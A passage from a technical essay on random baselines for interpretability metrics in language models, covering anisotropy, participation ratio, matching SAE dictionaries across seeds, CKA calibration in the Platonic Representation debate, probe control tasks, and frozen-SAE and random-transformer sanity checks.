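Cosines between real activations are often this high. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) found average cosines between 0.74 and 0.98 for random pairs of code samples across the layers of three models. They also divided the length of the mean activation by the average length of an activation. By the formula, the square of this ratio should be close to the average cosine. In CodeLlama the squared ratio ranges from 0.72 to 0.98 (the ratio itself from 0.85 to 0.99), and the average cosine ranges from 0.74 to 0.97. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual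 LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

The mean can grow a great deal with depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations for each vocabulary token and compares these averages with their common center. In GPT-2, the center's distance from the origin rises from 35 to 379 across the layers. A token's average typically lies about 0.8 times that distance from the center in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. By the formula, this change would raise the average cosine from about 0.6 to 0.9.

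Subtracting the mean removes the effect. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between activation cluster centers in Pythia-160m, a small language model, fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after centering. In a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

A high average cosine doesn't show how evenly the deviations spread. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured both properties in 21 models. Random pairs of activations had an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But at the layers they examined, OPT needed 3,477 principal components to explain 98% of the variance, while Qwen3 needed two. Computing PR without centering would hide this difference, because an average cosine of 0.99 forces the result close to 1 in both models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for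 the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes PR on centered data for this reason.

Researchers have used "anisotropy" for both phenomena since the early work. In 2019 Ethayarajh described language model activations as occupying a narrow cone, in which any two vectors look similar. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel pointed to a few "rogue" dimensions that dominate cosine similarity. According to Holmström and colleagues, Biś and colleagues argued the same year that much of the apparent anisotropy comes from a shift shared by all the activations, and that they are closer to isotropic once the mean is subtracted.

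Researchers also stopped treating anisotropy as simply a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons. Some early conclusions depended on unreliable measures of isotropy, and the attention mechanism may produce anisotropy by itself. A perfectly isotropic space is also not always compatible with activations that form clusters, so a model that has learned to distinguish things should probably have uneven activations.

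The shared mean m has little effect on mean-difference directions, because it is part of both averages and cancels in the subtraction. It does affect comparisons between raw activations, and between the average activation on sycophantic answers and the average on refusals if nothing is subtracted from either. The sycophancy and refusal directions in the running example are mean differences, so only the shape of the deviations affects their cosine of 0.08.

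### Uneven lengths and massive activations

The 1/√PR law also replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. This introduces little error if all the vectors have nearly the same length. For normally distributed data, the standard deviation of the squared length is √(2/PR) times its mean, which is 22% when PR is 40.

The law can be quite inaccurate when the PR is very small. The cigar-shaped cloud with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has a PR of 100/82, or 1.22, so the law predicts an average squared cosine of 0.82, but the exact value for normally distributed points is 0.625. The cosines also cluster near 1 and −1 instead of following a bell curve, so their standard deviation is a poor guide to how rare a given value is.

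Lengths can also vary because a few activations are enormous. If one token in 1,000 has an activation 100 times as long as the others, and these long activations all point in the same direction, they account for about 91% of the variance and lower PR to about 1.2. But they don't change the cosine between two ordinary tokens if the researcher leaves them out of the mean.

Transformers do produce activations like this. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tracked six models, from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. At certain layers, the activation at the token that marks the start of the text becomes far longer than the rest. The paper proves that this forces one direction to dominate the set of activations. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these very large activations appear abruptly in a single layer and keep a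 stable direction afterwards.

Massive values can severely distort summary statistics. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) computed an entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, that measures how evenly activations use the available directions. The entropy fell to nearly zero in the middle layers of an ordinary transformer with 2 billion parameters. The researchers did not center the activations, so a shared mean could also contribute to the drop.

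In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced much of the variance to individual coordinates. In one set of activations from the text of users' requests, coordinate 458 accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and coordinate 788 accounted for 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3-7B, the coordinate with the most variance accounted for only 1.4%. PR was 1.0 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 43 for OLMo.

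A PR of 1.5 means that some direction holds at least two thirds of the variance, because the sum of the squared shares is never more than the largest share. In Llama that is twice what coordinate 788 holds, so several coordinates must vary together, and the two large coordinates can't be the whole explanation.

Reblitz-Richardson then divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives all coordinates equal variance but keeps their correlations. PR rose to 39 for Qwen, 89 for Llama and 94 for OLMo. So outside the few massive coordinates, Qwen's and Llama's activations do vary in many directions. (The rescaling also changes which directions count as similar, so a researcher has to compute the cosines in the rescaled space as well.)

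### How small is PR in practice?

PR can also be small for reasons other than massive coordinates. Reblitz-Richardson also measured it at the decision token, the formatting token at the end of the prompt where the model's decision to refuse or comply can be read. For three of the four models, Reblitz-Richardson also reports PR at content positions, both at the last token of the request and averaged over its tokens. The table adds the cosine spread that each PR implies.

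| Model | PR at decision token | Implied cosine spread | PR at content positions | Implied cosine spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 0.26 | 40.4 to 62.8 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.34 | 32.7 to 42.4 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 0.31 | 26.7 to 97.3 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 0.33 | not measured | |

Cosines between uniformly random directions would have a spread of 0.016 in Llama and 0.017 in Qwen. At the decision token, cosines between unrelated vectors from the data are about 20 times as large.

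At the decision token, the activations vary in few directions because thousands of coordinates vary together, not because any single coordinate dominates. The largest coordinate in OLMo holds 0.2% of the variance there, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raises PR only from 14.7 to 20.3. Reblitz-Richardson also shuffled each coordinate separately across the texts, which keeps its variance but destroys its correlations with the others. The real PR was only 4% to 8% of the shuffled one. The low PR is perhaps unsurprising, since this token is the same in every prompt.

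The content-position values are probably too low. Each comes from 240 texts, and 240 points can vary in at most 239 directions. For normally distributed data, 1/PR measured from n points is too large by about 1/n. Perfectly isotropic activations in 4,096 dimensions would then give a PR of about 226 instead of 4,096, and a measured 97 would correspond to a true value of around 160. The correction is negligible at the decision token, where it raises the PR from 14.7 to less than 16.

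PR also depends on the layer and the texts. Oskin trained small 768-dimensional GPT-2-style models and found a PR of about 10 in the middle of the network and at least 70 at the final layer. Reblitz-Richardson found PRs of 1.0 and 42 for two sets of content positions in Qwen. Because a model has no single PR, researchers have to measure it at the same layer and token position as the directions being studied, and on similar texts.

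Larger models do not necessarily spread their variation over more directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on prompts that call for a one-token answer. The part of the residual stream most closely tied to the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions at every model width. The method caps each of this part's two main pieces at 12 dimensions, which limits how large the figure could get, and the rest of the stream does grow with width. Still, if PR stays constant as d grows, 1/√d becomes a worse guide to the cosines of learned directions.

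### A measured cutoff in Llama

A researcher can also measure the spread of cosines directly instead of using the formula. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* for the vectors that successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream. On the same token, the vectors from two adjacent layers have an average cosine of about −0.2, which suggests that each layer partly cancels what the previous one added. They count a cosine of −0.1 or lower as a correction because the distribution dips there between its two peaks.

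For uniformly random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the correction cutoff, a cosine of −0.1, is 6.4 standard deviations below zero, and fewer than one pair in ten billion would reach it. Patrawala and colleagues built a baseline from the model's own activations by pairing one layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's contribution on a different token. Both vectors kept their usual distribution but had no particular reason to cancel. Over layers 4 to 19, the cosines had a mean of −0.00375 and a standard deviation of 0.0327, about twice the value for random directions. This puts the cutoff 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about one unrelated pair in 600 would count as a correction.

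The layers' contributions are anisotropic, with 500 to 800 principal components holding 80% of the variance, where an isotropic distribution would need about 3,277. The derivation of the 1/√PR law extends to two such layers with covariance matrices A and B. Their average squared inner product is tr(AB), and their average squared cosine is about tr(AB)/(tr A × tr B). A cosine spread of 0.0327 corresponds to about 940 effective dimensions. That is less than a quarter of 4,096 but far above any PR in the table, so what single layers add on ordinary text is much more varied than the accumulated activations at a decision token.

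The better baseline weakens the evidence but doesn't overturn it, because a typical cosine of −0.2 is still six standard deviations from the baseline. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both baselines treat adjacent layers as independent, even though each layer's input includes the previous layer's contribution. A cosine far from the baseline therefore shows that the layers are related, but not how. To test for a causal link, they scaled one layer's contribution up and down before passing it on. The next layer's opposing contribution grew and shrank roughly in proportion.

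### The cosine of 0.08 again

If the researcher's sycophancy and refusal directions come from a layer and position with a PR of 40, which is well within the range for content positions, the cosine between two unrelated mean differences would have a standard deviation of 1/√40, or 0.158. The observed cosine of 0.08 would then be half a standard deviation from zero, compared with five under the assumption of uniformly random directions. Around 61% of unrelated pairs would have a cosine at least this large in absolute value, compared with one in 3.4 million pairs of uniformly random directions.

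The cosine would have to be 0.32 to be two standard deviations from zero at this PR. A cosine of 0.08 would be that far from zero if PR were 625. Researchers can avoid the approximation by drawing random vectors with the measured covariance and computing their cosines, but this method also becomes uninformative when PR is close to 1.

The earlier calculation correctly showed that a cosine of 0.08 is strong evidence against the two directions being independent, uniformly random vectors. But the researcher already knew they weren't, having computed both from the same model's activations. The cosine is not evidence that sycophancy and refusal are more closely related than any other two contrasts from that layer.

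## When does a random baseline score well above zero?

A random direction has a cosine near zero with any direction fixed in advance. Researchers often report a different measure, such as the closest match in a dictionary, the best of 32 layers, or the accuracy of a classifier with thousands of trained weights. Random vectors can score far above zero on these measures, even when the data are perfectly isotropic, because the researcher picks the best result or trains the classifier after drawing the vectors.

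### The best of many random directions

Suppose that instead of building a refusal direction, the researcher had compared the sycophancy direction with all 32,768 entries of an SAE dictionary. The closest entry had a cosine of 0.08, and its label was "refusal". To judge this result, we need to know the largest cosine that 32,768 random directions would have produced.

By the cap bound, a single random direction has a cosine of t or more with probability at most exp(−dt²/2). The chance that at least one of m random directions reaches t is at most m times as large. This bound is uninformative as long as it is above 1, and it falls to 1 at

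t = √(2 ln m / d)

Beyond this value the bound drops quickly, so the largest cosine rarely exceeds it by much. For m = 32,768 and d = 4,096, the formula gives 0.071, which is 4.6 times the standard deviation of a single random cosine. This is slightly too high, since the largest cosine actually averages about 0.065. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) quotes a correction from extreme value theory that lowers the figure to 0.063. The table gives averages calculated from the exact distribution of the cosine.

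| Dimensions (d) | Standard deviation of one random cosine | Average largest cosine among 2,048 | Average largest cosine among 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.054 | 0.065 |

The researcher's 0.08 is therefore only slightly above what the search would typically find by chance, though it is still unusual. A single random direction reaches +0.08 about once in 6.8 million draws, but the best of 32,768 reaches it about once in 200 searches. A search would have to cover about 4.7 million random directions to have an even chance of reaching +0.08.

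This correction assumes uniformly random directions. If the dictionary entries were instead spread over the layer's axes like activations with a PR of 40, the closest of 32,768 unrelated entries would typically have a cosine of around 0.6, so 0.08 would be unusually low.

The formula's value grows slowly with the number of candidates, because it depends on the square root of that number's logarithm. Squaring the number of candidates, to about a billion, raises the value only from 0.071 to 0.10. For the same reason, even a small search raises the best score noticeably. The best of 32 independent comparisons, such as one per layer, averages about two standard deviations above zero.

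### Matching SAE dictionaries across seeds

SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed. If SAEs find the features a model uses, two runs with different seeds should find the same ones. But each run orders its dictionary entries arbitrarily, so researchers have to match them first, usually by pairing each entry with its closest counterpart in the other dictionary. A common score, the mean maximum cosine similarity, averages the cosines of these best matches. Because each term is the largest of many cosines, two dictionaries of random directions also get a positive score.

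In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived this baseline from the order statistics of random cosines (the distributions of the largest, the second largest and so on). The predictions were within 0.03% of measured baselines in spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then trained SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. After long training, their similarity across seeds levelled off at 0.73, only 2.44 times the random value. This implies a random value of about 0.30, the same as in the table for 2,048 entries.

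On Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024 dimensions, the similarity was 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. This multiple is larger than the small model's mainly because the random value is lower in a bigger space, not because the SAEs agreed better. The largest dictionary had ten times as many entries as the activations' effective rank (another measure of effective dimension), which can't exceed 1,024. It therefore had at most about 10,000 entries, so the random value was at most 0.12 and the similarity was at most about 0.57, well below the small model's 0.73.

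The random baseline also affects when a researcher would stop training. In Liu's small model, the reconstruction error had levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity across seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the similarity can be within 1.5% of the random value when reconstruction appears to have converged. Without the baseline, a researcher might mistake a cosine of 0.30 at that point for partial agreement.

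A score above the null isn't enough to show learned structure either. When Liu reset inactive dictionary entries during training, the similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later fell below that of ordinary training. Liu attributes the jump to training dynamics rather than learned structure.

A random baseline has to include the same search as the real measurement. *PhysSAE* does this by repeating the whole matching on two random dictionaries of the same size. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) instead draws candidate partners at random, and compares an average cosine of 0.724 for matched entries with 0.034 for the random ones. But the matches were selected from dictionaries of 1,280 entries, and the highest cosine among 1,280 random directions averages more than three standard deviations above zero. The search probably can't explain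 a cosine as high as 0.724, but the comparison exaggerates how far the matches exceed chance.

Another solution is to count only very close matches. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched entries once by the directions that detect a feature (the encoder) and once by the directions that write it back (the decoder). They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two entries, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, 30% of features were shared. The closest of 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07, so searching a large dictionary for the closest entry can't by itself have produced these matches.

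Many of the features that failed to match were still easy to interpret. In Pythia-160M, one entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its alignment with its partner in the other SAE was 0.10, lower than the 0.15 typically reached by the closest of 32,768 random directions. The matching is one-to-one, so an entry's partner isn't always its nearest neighbour. An entry can therefore have a convincing description even if a second training run finds nothing like it.

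### Too few inputs for the number of dimensions

Researchers who compare two different models can't match directions in this way, because the models' activation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. They run both models on the same n inputs and measure how similarly the inputs are arranged in the two spaces. A popular score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other. CKA runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated models can score well above 0.

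CKA starts from the cross-covariance matrix of the two models, which is d_x × d_y if the first model has d_x coordinates and the second has d_y. Each entry measures how much one coordinate of the first model and one coordinate of the second rise and fall together over the n inputs.

Gröger and colleagues work out how large this matrix is when the activations are independent. Assume that every coordinate has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others in its model. An entry is the sum of n products, divided by n − 1. If the coordinates had known averages of zero, each product would add 1 to the variance of the sum. Subtracting the measured averages costs one input's worth of variation, so the variance of the sum is n − 1. Dividing by n − 1 leaves each entry with a variance of 1/(n − 1). There are d_x d_y entries, so their squares add up on average to

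d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs, a typical entry is about 0.03. But with 4,096 coordinates in each model, there are 16.8 million entries, and their squares add up to about 16,400.

CKA divides this total by the product of the sizes of the two models' own covariance matrices. For two models of width d, that product is about d when inputs are plentiful, so unrelated models have a CKA of about (d²/n)/d, or d/n. When inputs are scarce, sampling noise inflates the denominator as well, and the baseline for normally distributed activations is about d/(n + d). It is 0.5 when there are as many inputs as dimensions and 0.89 when there are eight times as many dimensions as inputs. A wider model can therefore seem more similar to other models just because it is wider.

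This also happens with related models. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two models share a fixed amount of structure and the number of inputs stays the same, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider, whatever its true value.

The derivation assumes isotropic activations. For anisotropic ones, the same derivation holds with PR in place of d, so anisotropy lowers the baseline for CKA, although it raises the baseline for cosines. If both models had a PR of 40, unrelated activations on 1,024 inputs would have a CKA of only about 0.04. How far the CKA baseline rises above zero in real models depends on how anisotropic their activations are, which researchers have to measure.

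Scores based on neighbours mostly avoid the problem. For each input, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap takes the k closest other inputs in each model and computes the share that the two sets have in common. If the models are unrelated, the second model's neighbours amount to a random choice of k from the other n − 1 inputs, so the expected share is

k / (n − 1)

With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%. The width of the model doesn't appear in the formula.

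### Plato, Aristotle and calibrated similarity

These baselines became important in a debate about whether AI models are converging. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one learned from images and another from text. Their evidence included similarity scores between vision and language models, which rose as the language models became more capable.

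More capable language models tend to be wider and deeper. Greater width raises the baseline for CKA, and greater depth adds a selection effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 scores. If these were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the chance mean. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

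Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which text goes with which image, repeating the search over layers, and using the 95th percentile of the resulting maximum scores as the new zero point. Each shuffle has to be the same for all layers. In simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The ratio of dimensions to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one set of activations fits the other after a rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

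So the representations of better language models match those of vision models more closely in which inputs are near each other, but not measurably in how near they are. A version of CKA that emphasizes short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that capable models converge on shared neighbourhoods. When they repeated the analysis with video models, neighbour overlap again rose with scale while CKA did not.

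Much of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis survives calibration. The convergence in neighbourhoods is strong, holds between images and text, and barely changes after calibration. If two models had exactly the same geometry, they would also have the same neighbours, so this evidence is what the Platonic hypothesis predicts. Gröger and colleagues say that their own hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, although Gröger and colleagues see no systematic trend in the calibrated CKA scores. But defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can no longer cite rising raw CKA scores as evidence that the overall geometry of the models is converging.

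### Classifiers that can fit any labels

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to find out whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and gives one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative.

Suppose we label each of n activations in d dimensions +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Finding weights w whose dot product with each activation equals its label means solving n linear equations in d unknowns. If n is at most d and no activation is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for any set of labels. A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional layer can therefore fit 4,000 randomly labelled examples with 100% accuracy. With twice as many examples as dimensions, a linear probe can still perfectly separate about half of all possible labellings.

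On its training data, then, a probe's chance level can be 100%. Testing on new examples removes most of the problem, as it did for Aamir and Bin Adil's direction for caving to pushback. But new examples can still overlap with the training data. If a probe predicts each word's part of speech, for example, most words in the test set also occur in the training set. A probe with enough capacity could score well by memorizing a label for each word, even if the network had never computed parts of speech.

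Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can only succeed by memorizing the labels, so its accuracy on the control task is a baseline that includes its ability to learn. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 95% on the control task would give little information about the network.

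### SAEs with frozen random parts

SAEs also have many trainable weights, so they raise the same question on a larger scale. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping one part at or near its random starting values. If the usual quality scores measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, these SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

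The SAE baseline has three versions. With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions never change, but the encoder still learns when to use them. With a frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each entry are random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and dictionary directions. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at least 0.8. Most experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 entries.

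The best frozen version scored close to a fully trained SAE on the four main measures. In reconstruction, it explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. On interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict from a short description whether an entry will be active on a text, it scored 0.87 against 0.90. In sparse probing, which picks the single entry that best detects a concept such as sentiment, its accuracy was 0.69 against 0.72. In causal editing, which tests whether changing a few entries can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak, the frozen version scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72.

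These figures come from more than one frozen SAE. The table shows the versions separately for one SAE design, with 160 active entries per token.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

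The reconstruction figure of 0.79 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than it sounds because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8 with its starting position). Among 73,728 random directions in this space, the closest to any given target starts at a cosine of about 0.09. Turning it 37 degrees toward the target raises the cosine to 0.67, just short of the 0.7 at which Paulo and Belrose count two features as the same. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance that a soft-frozen direction could match an arbitrary feature exactly is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a partial match can be enough for reconstruction or detection.

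But the scores don't depend entirely on this freedom. When Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of 0.95, which limits the best match to about 0.40, the SAE still explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on causal editing.

Truly frozen directions explain much less variance, but still far more than a fixed random subspace would. A subspace spanned by 160 random directions would capture 160/2,304 of the variance on average, or 7%. The SAE with uniformly random frozen directions explained 43%, because its encoder can choose a different 160 of the 73,728 directions for each activation. Drawing the frozen directions from a distribution with the covariance of real activations, as in the table, raised this to 57%.

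Interpretability and probing scores both depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. In the two versions with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder trains freely, so these scores test the trained part of the SAE, which makes the close results less surprising. The version with a frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison. About 30% of its entries had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its probing accuracy was 0.638. That accuracy is well above guessing, probably because some of 73,728 random patterns will correlate with any concept. Korznikov and colleagues also make this point about dictionary size, which is another example of the selection effect.

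Some of these scores are also well above zero even when an intervention does nothing. The causal editing score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527. A gap this small could mean that the frozen SAE is nearly as good as the trained one, or that neither has much effect.

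Noise makes small gaps even harder to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the benchmark that supplies several of these scores and found that two of its metrics, neither of them in the table, should not be used. Chanin also found reseed noise and weak discrimination between SAEs in the remaining metrics. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times over three layers of two models. The trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Each SAE had only three seeds, so some of the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

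Trained SAEs usually beat random baselines, but on some metrics the margin is so small that a good score isn't evidence of meaningful features.

A separate experiment with artificial data supports this more directly, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. One SAE design explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The TopK design recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

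### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

The frozen baselines randomize the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead and trained ordinary SAEs on its activations. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Some versions kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors the network looks up for each token), and others randomized these too.

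In the larger models, the interpretability scores for trained and random transformers largely overlapped, but in small models such as Pythia-70M the random versions did worse. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between trained and random transformers. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector at every token position, so the same word got a different vector each time. With this input, the interpretability scores fell close to chance.

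The difference between these two controls helps explain the result. A random transformer still receives real text, where particular words recur and most words are rare. Its random weights produce similar activations each time the same word appears, so an SAE can easily learn an entry that responds to one word, and a language model can easily describe that entry. The entry is interpretable, but it reflects the text rather than anything the transformer has learned.

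Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones by computing the entropy of the tokens that activate each entry. This entropy is low if the entry responds to one token and high if it responds to many. In trained models, it increased from early to late layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth.

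### What SAE researchers can still claim

Heap and colleagues conclude that aggregate interpretability scores are insufficient, not that trained SAEs find nothing. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring method. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their work a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

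The instability across seeds also looks less serious on closer inspection. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on the same GPT-2 layer. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, again counting a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. Removing them hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features did, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

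The directions of the unstable features differed from run to run, but together they spanned similar subspaces, so the features weren't pure noise. Different seeds seem to divide up the same region of the activation space in different ways. This supports claims about the region but not about any one direction.

Consistency also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report an average correlation of about 0.80 between matched features from different runs, and argue that reporting consistency should be a standard part of evaluation. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older SAE design.

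The most direct defence is a test of what features do. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a layer of a vision model, either DINOv2 or SigLIP, and recorded the change in the model's output. Li then did the same with the matched feature from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In the three settings tested, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed.

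Li also matched features with SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed random, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. These pairs had almost no chance of passing. By Li's formula, two features can agree this closely at the edited layer only if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.87, far higher than a search through a few thousand random directions could find. In two of the three settings, Li ran a more demanding control with SAEs trained on Gaussian vectors that had the same covariance as the real activations, and at most one of 2,560 pairs passed.

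The result is convincing mainly because the pass mark is strict, and less because the pairs beat chance. When a pair passes, two independent training runs found features with nearly the same effect on the model. But in the worst of the three settings, 88% of matched features failed this test, so a researcher who finds a feature in one SAE still has to check whether another run would have found it.

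## What can replace the uniformly random direction?

A null is a procedure that repeats a measurement without the relation a researcher wants to claim. It keeps some features of the real measurement and destroys others, so a result that beats the null must depend on something the null destroyed. A uniformly random direction keeps only the number of dimensions. A learned direction might beat it because of the concept it is named after, but also because activations vary more along some axes than others, or because the researcher fitted the direction to data. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs nulls that also keep the uneven variance or the fitting step.

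### Reshaping the activations

One option is to keep the uniformly random direction and transform the activations until the comparison is fair. The simplest transformation is centering, but it doesn't change a mean-difference direction because subtracting one mean from the other already cancels the shared mean.

Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, correlations between coordinates kept PR below 100 even after this step, so uniformly random directions would still be a poor baseline.

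Whitening removes the correlations too. It divides the activations by √λᵢ along each principal component, so every direction has variance 1. PR then equals d, and uniformly random directions become a fair baseline.

But whitening also changes the cosine being tested. In the cigar-shaped cloud with variances of 9 and 1 along its axes, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), measured along those axes, are orthogonal. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so the directions become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), with a cosine of −0.8. A cosine in the whitened space therefore measures overlap relative to the spread of the activations, not overlap between the vectors a researcher would add to the residual stream.

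Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. Neuroscientists have this problem with neurons whose activity barely changes. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* used recordings from monkeys. It excluded 23 units whose firing varied by less than 0.5 spikes per second, then scaled the rest to a standard deviation of 1. Poor estimates of such small standard deviations would have given the excluded units too much weight.

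### Gaussian draws with the same covariance

Another option is to leave the activations unchanged and draw random vectors that match their covariance. The researcher collects activations from the same layer and token position as the direction under test, computes their covariance matrix Σ, and finds a matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ, for example by Cholesky factorization. If g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, Lg has covariance Σ. Scaling Lg to length one gives a covariance-matched random direction.

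These vectors vary along each principal component as much as the activations do, so they reproduce the 1/√PR spread of cosines, but not clusters or heavy tails. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, points out that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds as little structure as possible beyond those two. A result that beats this null depends on more than the covariance. If a result doesn't beat it, the covariance is enough to explain the result, though the test may have been too weak to detect anything else.

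Researchers should check that the null really has the properties it is supposed to keep. Quigley compares the PR of the random draws with that of the data, and treats a gap of more than three standard deviations as a failure. (One cause of failure is having fewer activations than dimensions, which leaves some directions with no estimated variance at all.)

### Random subspaces in motor cortex

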